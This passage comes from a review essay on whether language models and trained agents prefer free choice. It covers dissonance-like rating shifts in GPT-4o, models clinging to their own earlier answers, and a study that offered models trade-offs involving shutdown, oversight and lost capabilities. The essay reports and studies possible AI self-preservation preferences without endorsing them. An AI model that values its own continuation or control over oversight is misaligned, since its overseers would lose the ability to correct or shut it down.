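| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings, in standard deviations from the average, moved towards the essay's position in both conditions, but further under "free choice". The extra shift looks larger for the favourable essays because the choice wording slightly raised all ratings. Compared with essays about the normal distribution, the extra shift was about 0.29 for the favourable essays and 0.27 for the critical ones. Another language model rated the quality of the essays, and differences in quality didn't explain the effect.

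In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected that any text in a conversation influences what a model writes next. They repeated the first part of the work and found that the ratings shifted with the essay's slant even when the user had supplied the essay. This weakens the comparison with human dissonance, which depends on people having written the essay themselves. But they didn't compare free choice with orders, so their data don't explain why the choice wording made a difference, though they argued more generally that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's output. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) responded that new data refute the criticism, and that they had described only a mimicry of human dissonance.

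This result is closer to chosen-item bias than to preference for choice, because GPT-4o never picked between having a choice and following an order. Copying human writing is a plausible explanation, since it contains many examples of people defending what they chose, but the experiment doesn't test this.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found a similar bias. A language model that could see its own earlier answer tended to keep it. The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed that answer to another model. The language model then switched answers 33% of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31% with it hidden. A model can therefore favour its own answers without learning anything from their outcomes.

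### From animals to networks

If a trained agent preferred free choice, that would show that its training or learning rule is enough to produce the preference, but not that pigeons or people acquired theirs in the same way. Finding the preference in animals is also weak evidence that a trained agent will have it. Rats, pigeons and monkeys share ancestors, bodies that need food, and many learning mechanisms, while a network shares with them only what its designers or training data gave it. A result with Q-learning also may not apply to an agent trained by policy gradients, and developers can change the algorithm between models.

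Similar behaviour in people and language models is weaker evidence of a shared cause than similar behaviour in people and pigeons, because language models are trained on text about human preferences. When a fitted learning rule describes both Claude's choices and a person's, Claude may have developed that rule itself, as the small transformers did, or it may have imitated people who learn that way. Networks trained without human text are a better test of whether reward learning alone can produce the preference for free choice.

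Some language models may have no stable preference to explain. Mikaelson (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models trade-offs involving shutdown, oversight, lost capabilities and leisure time, and varied how much was at stake. Only 5 of 48 combinations of model and trade-off showed a coherent preference, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. A model that doesn't respond consistently to what is at stake may never become indifferent between the free and forced options, however large the reward for the forced one. One set of choices could also make it seem to want control when a different wording would have reversed the result.
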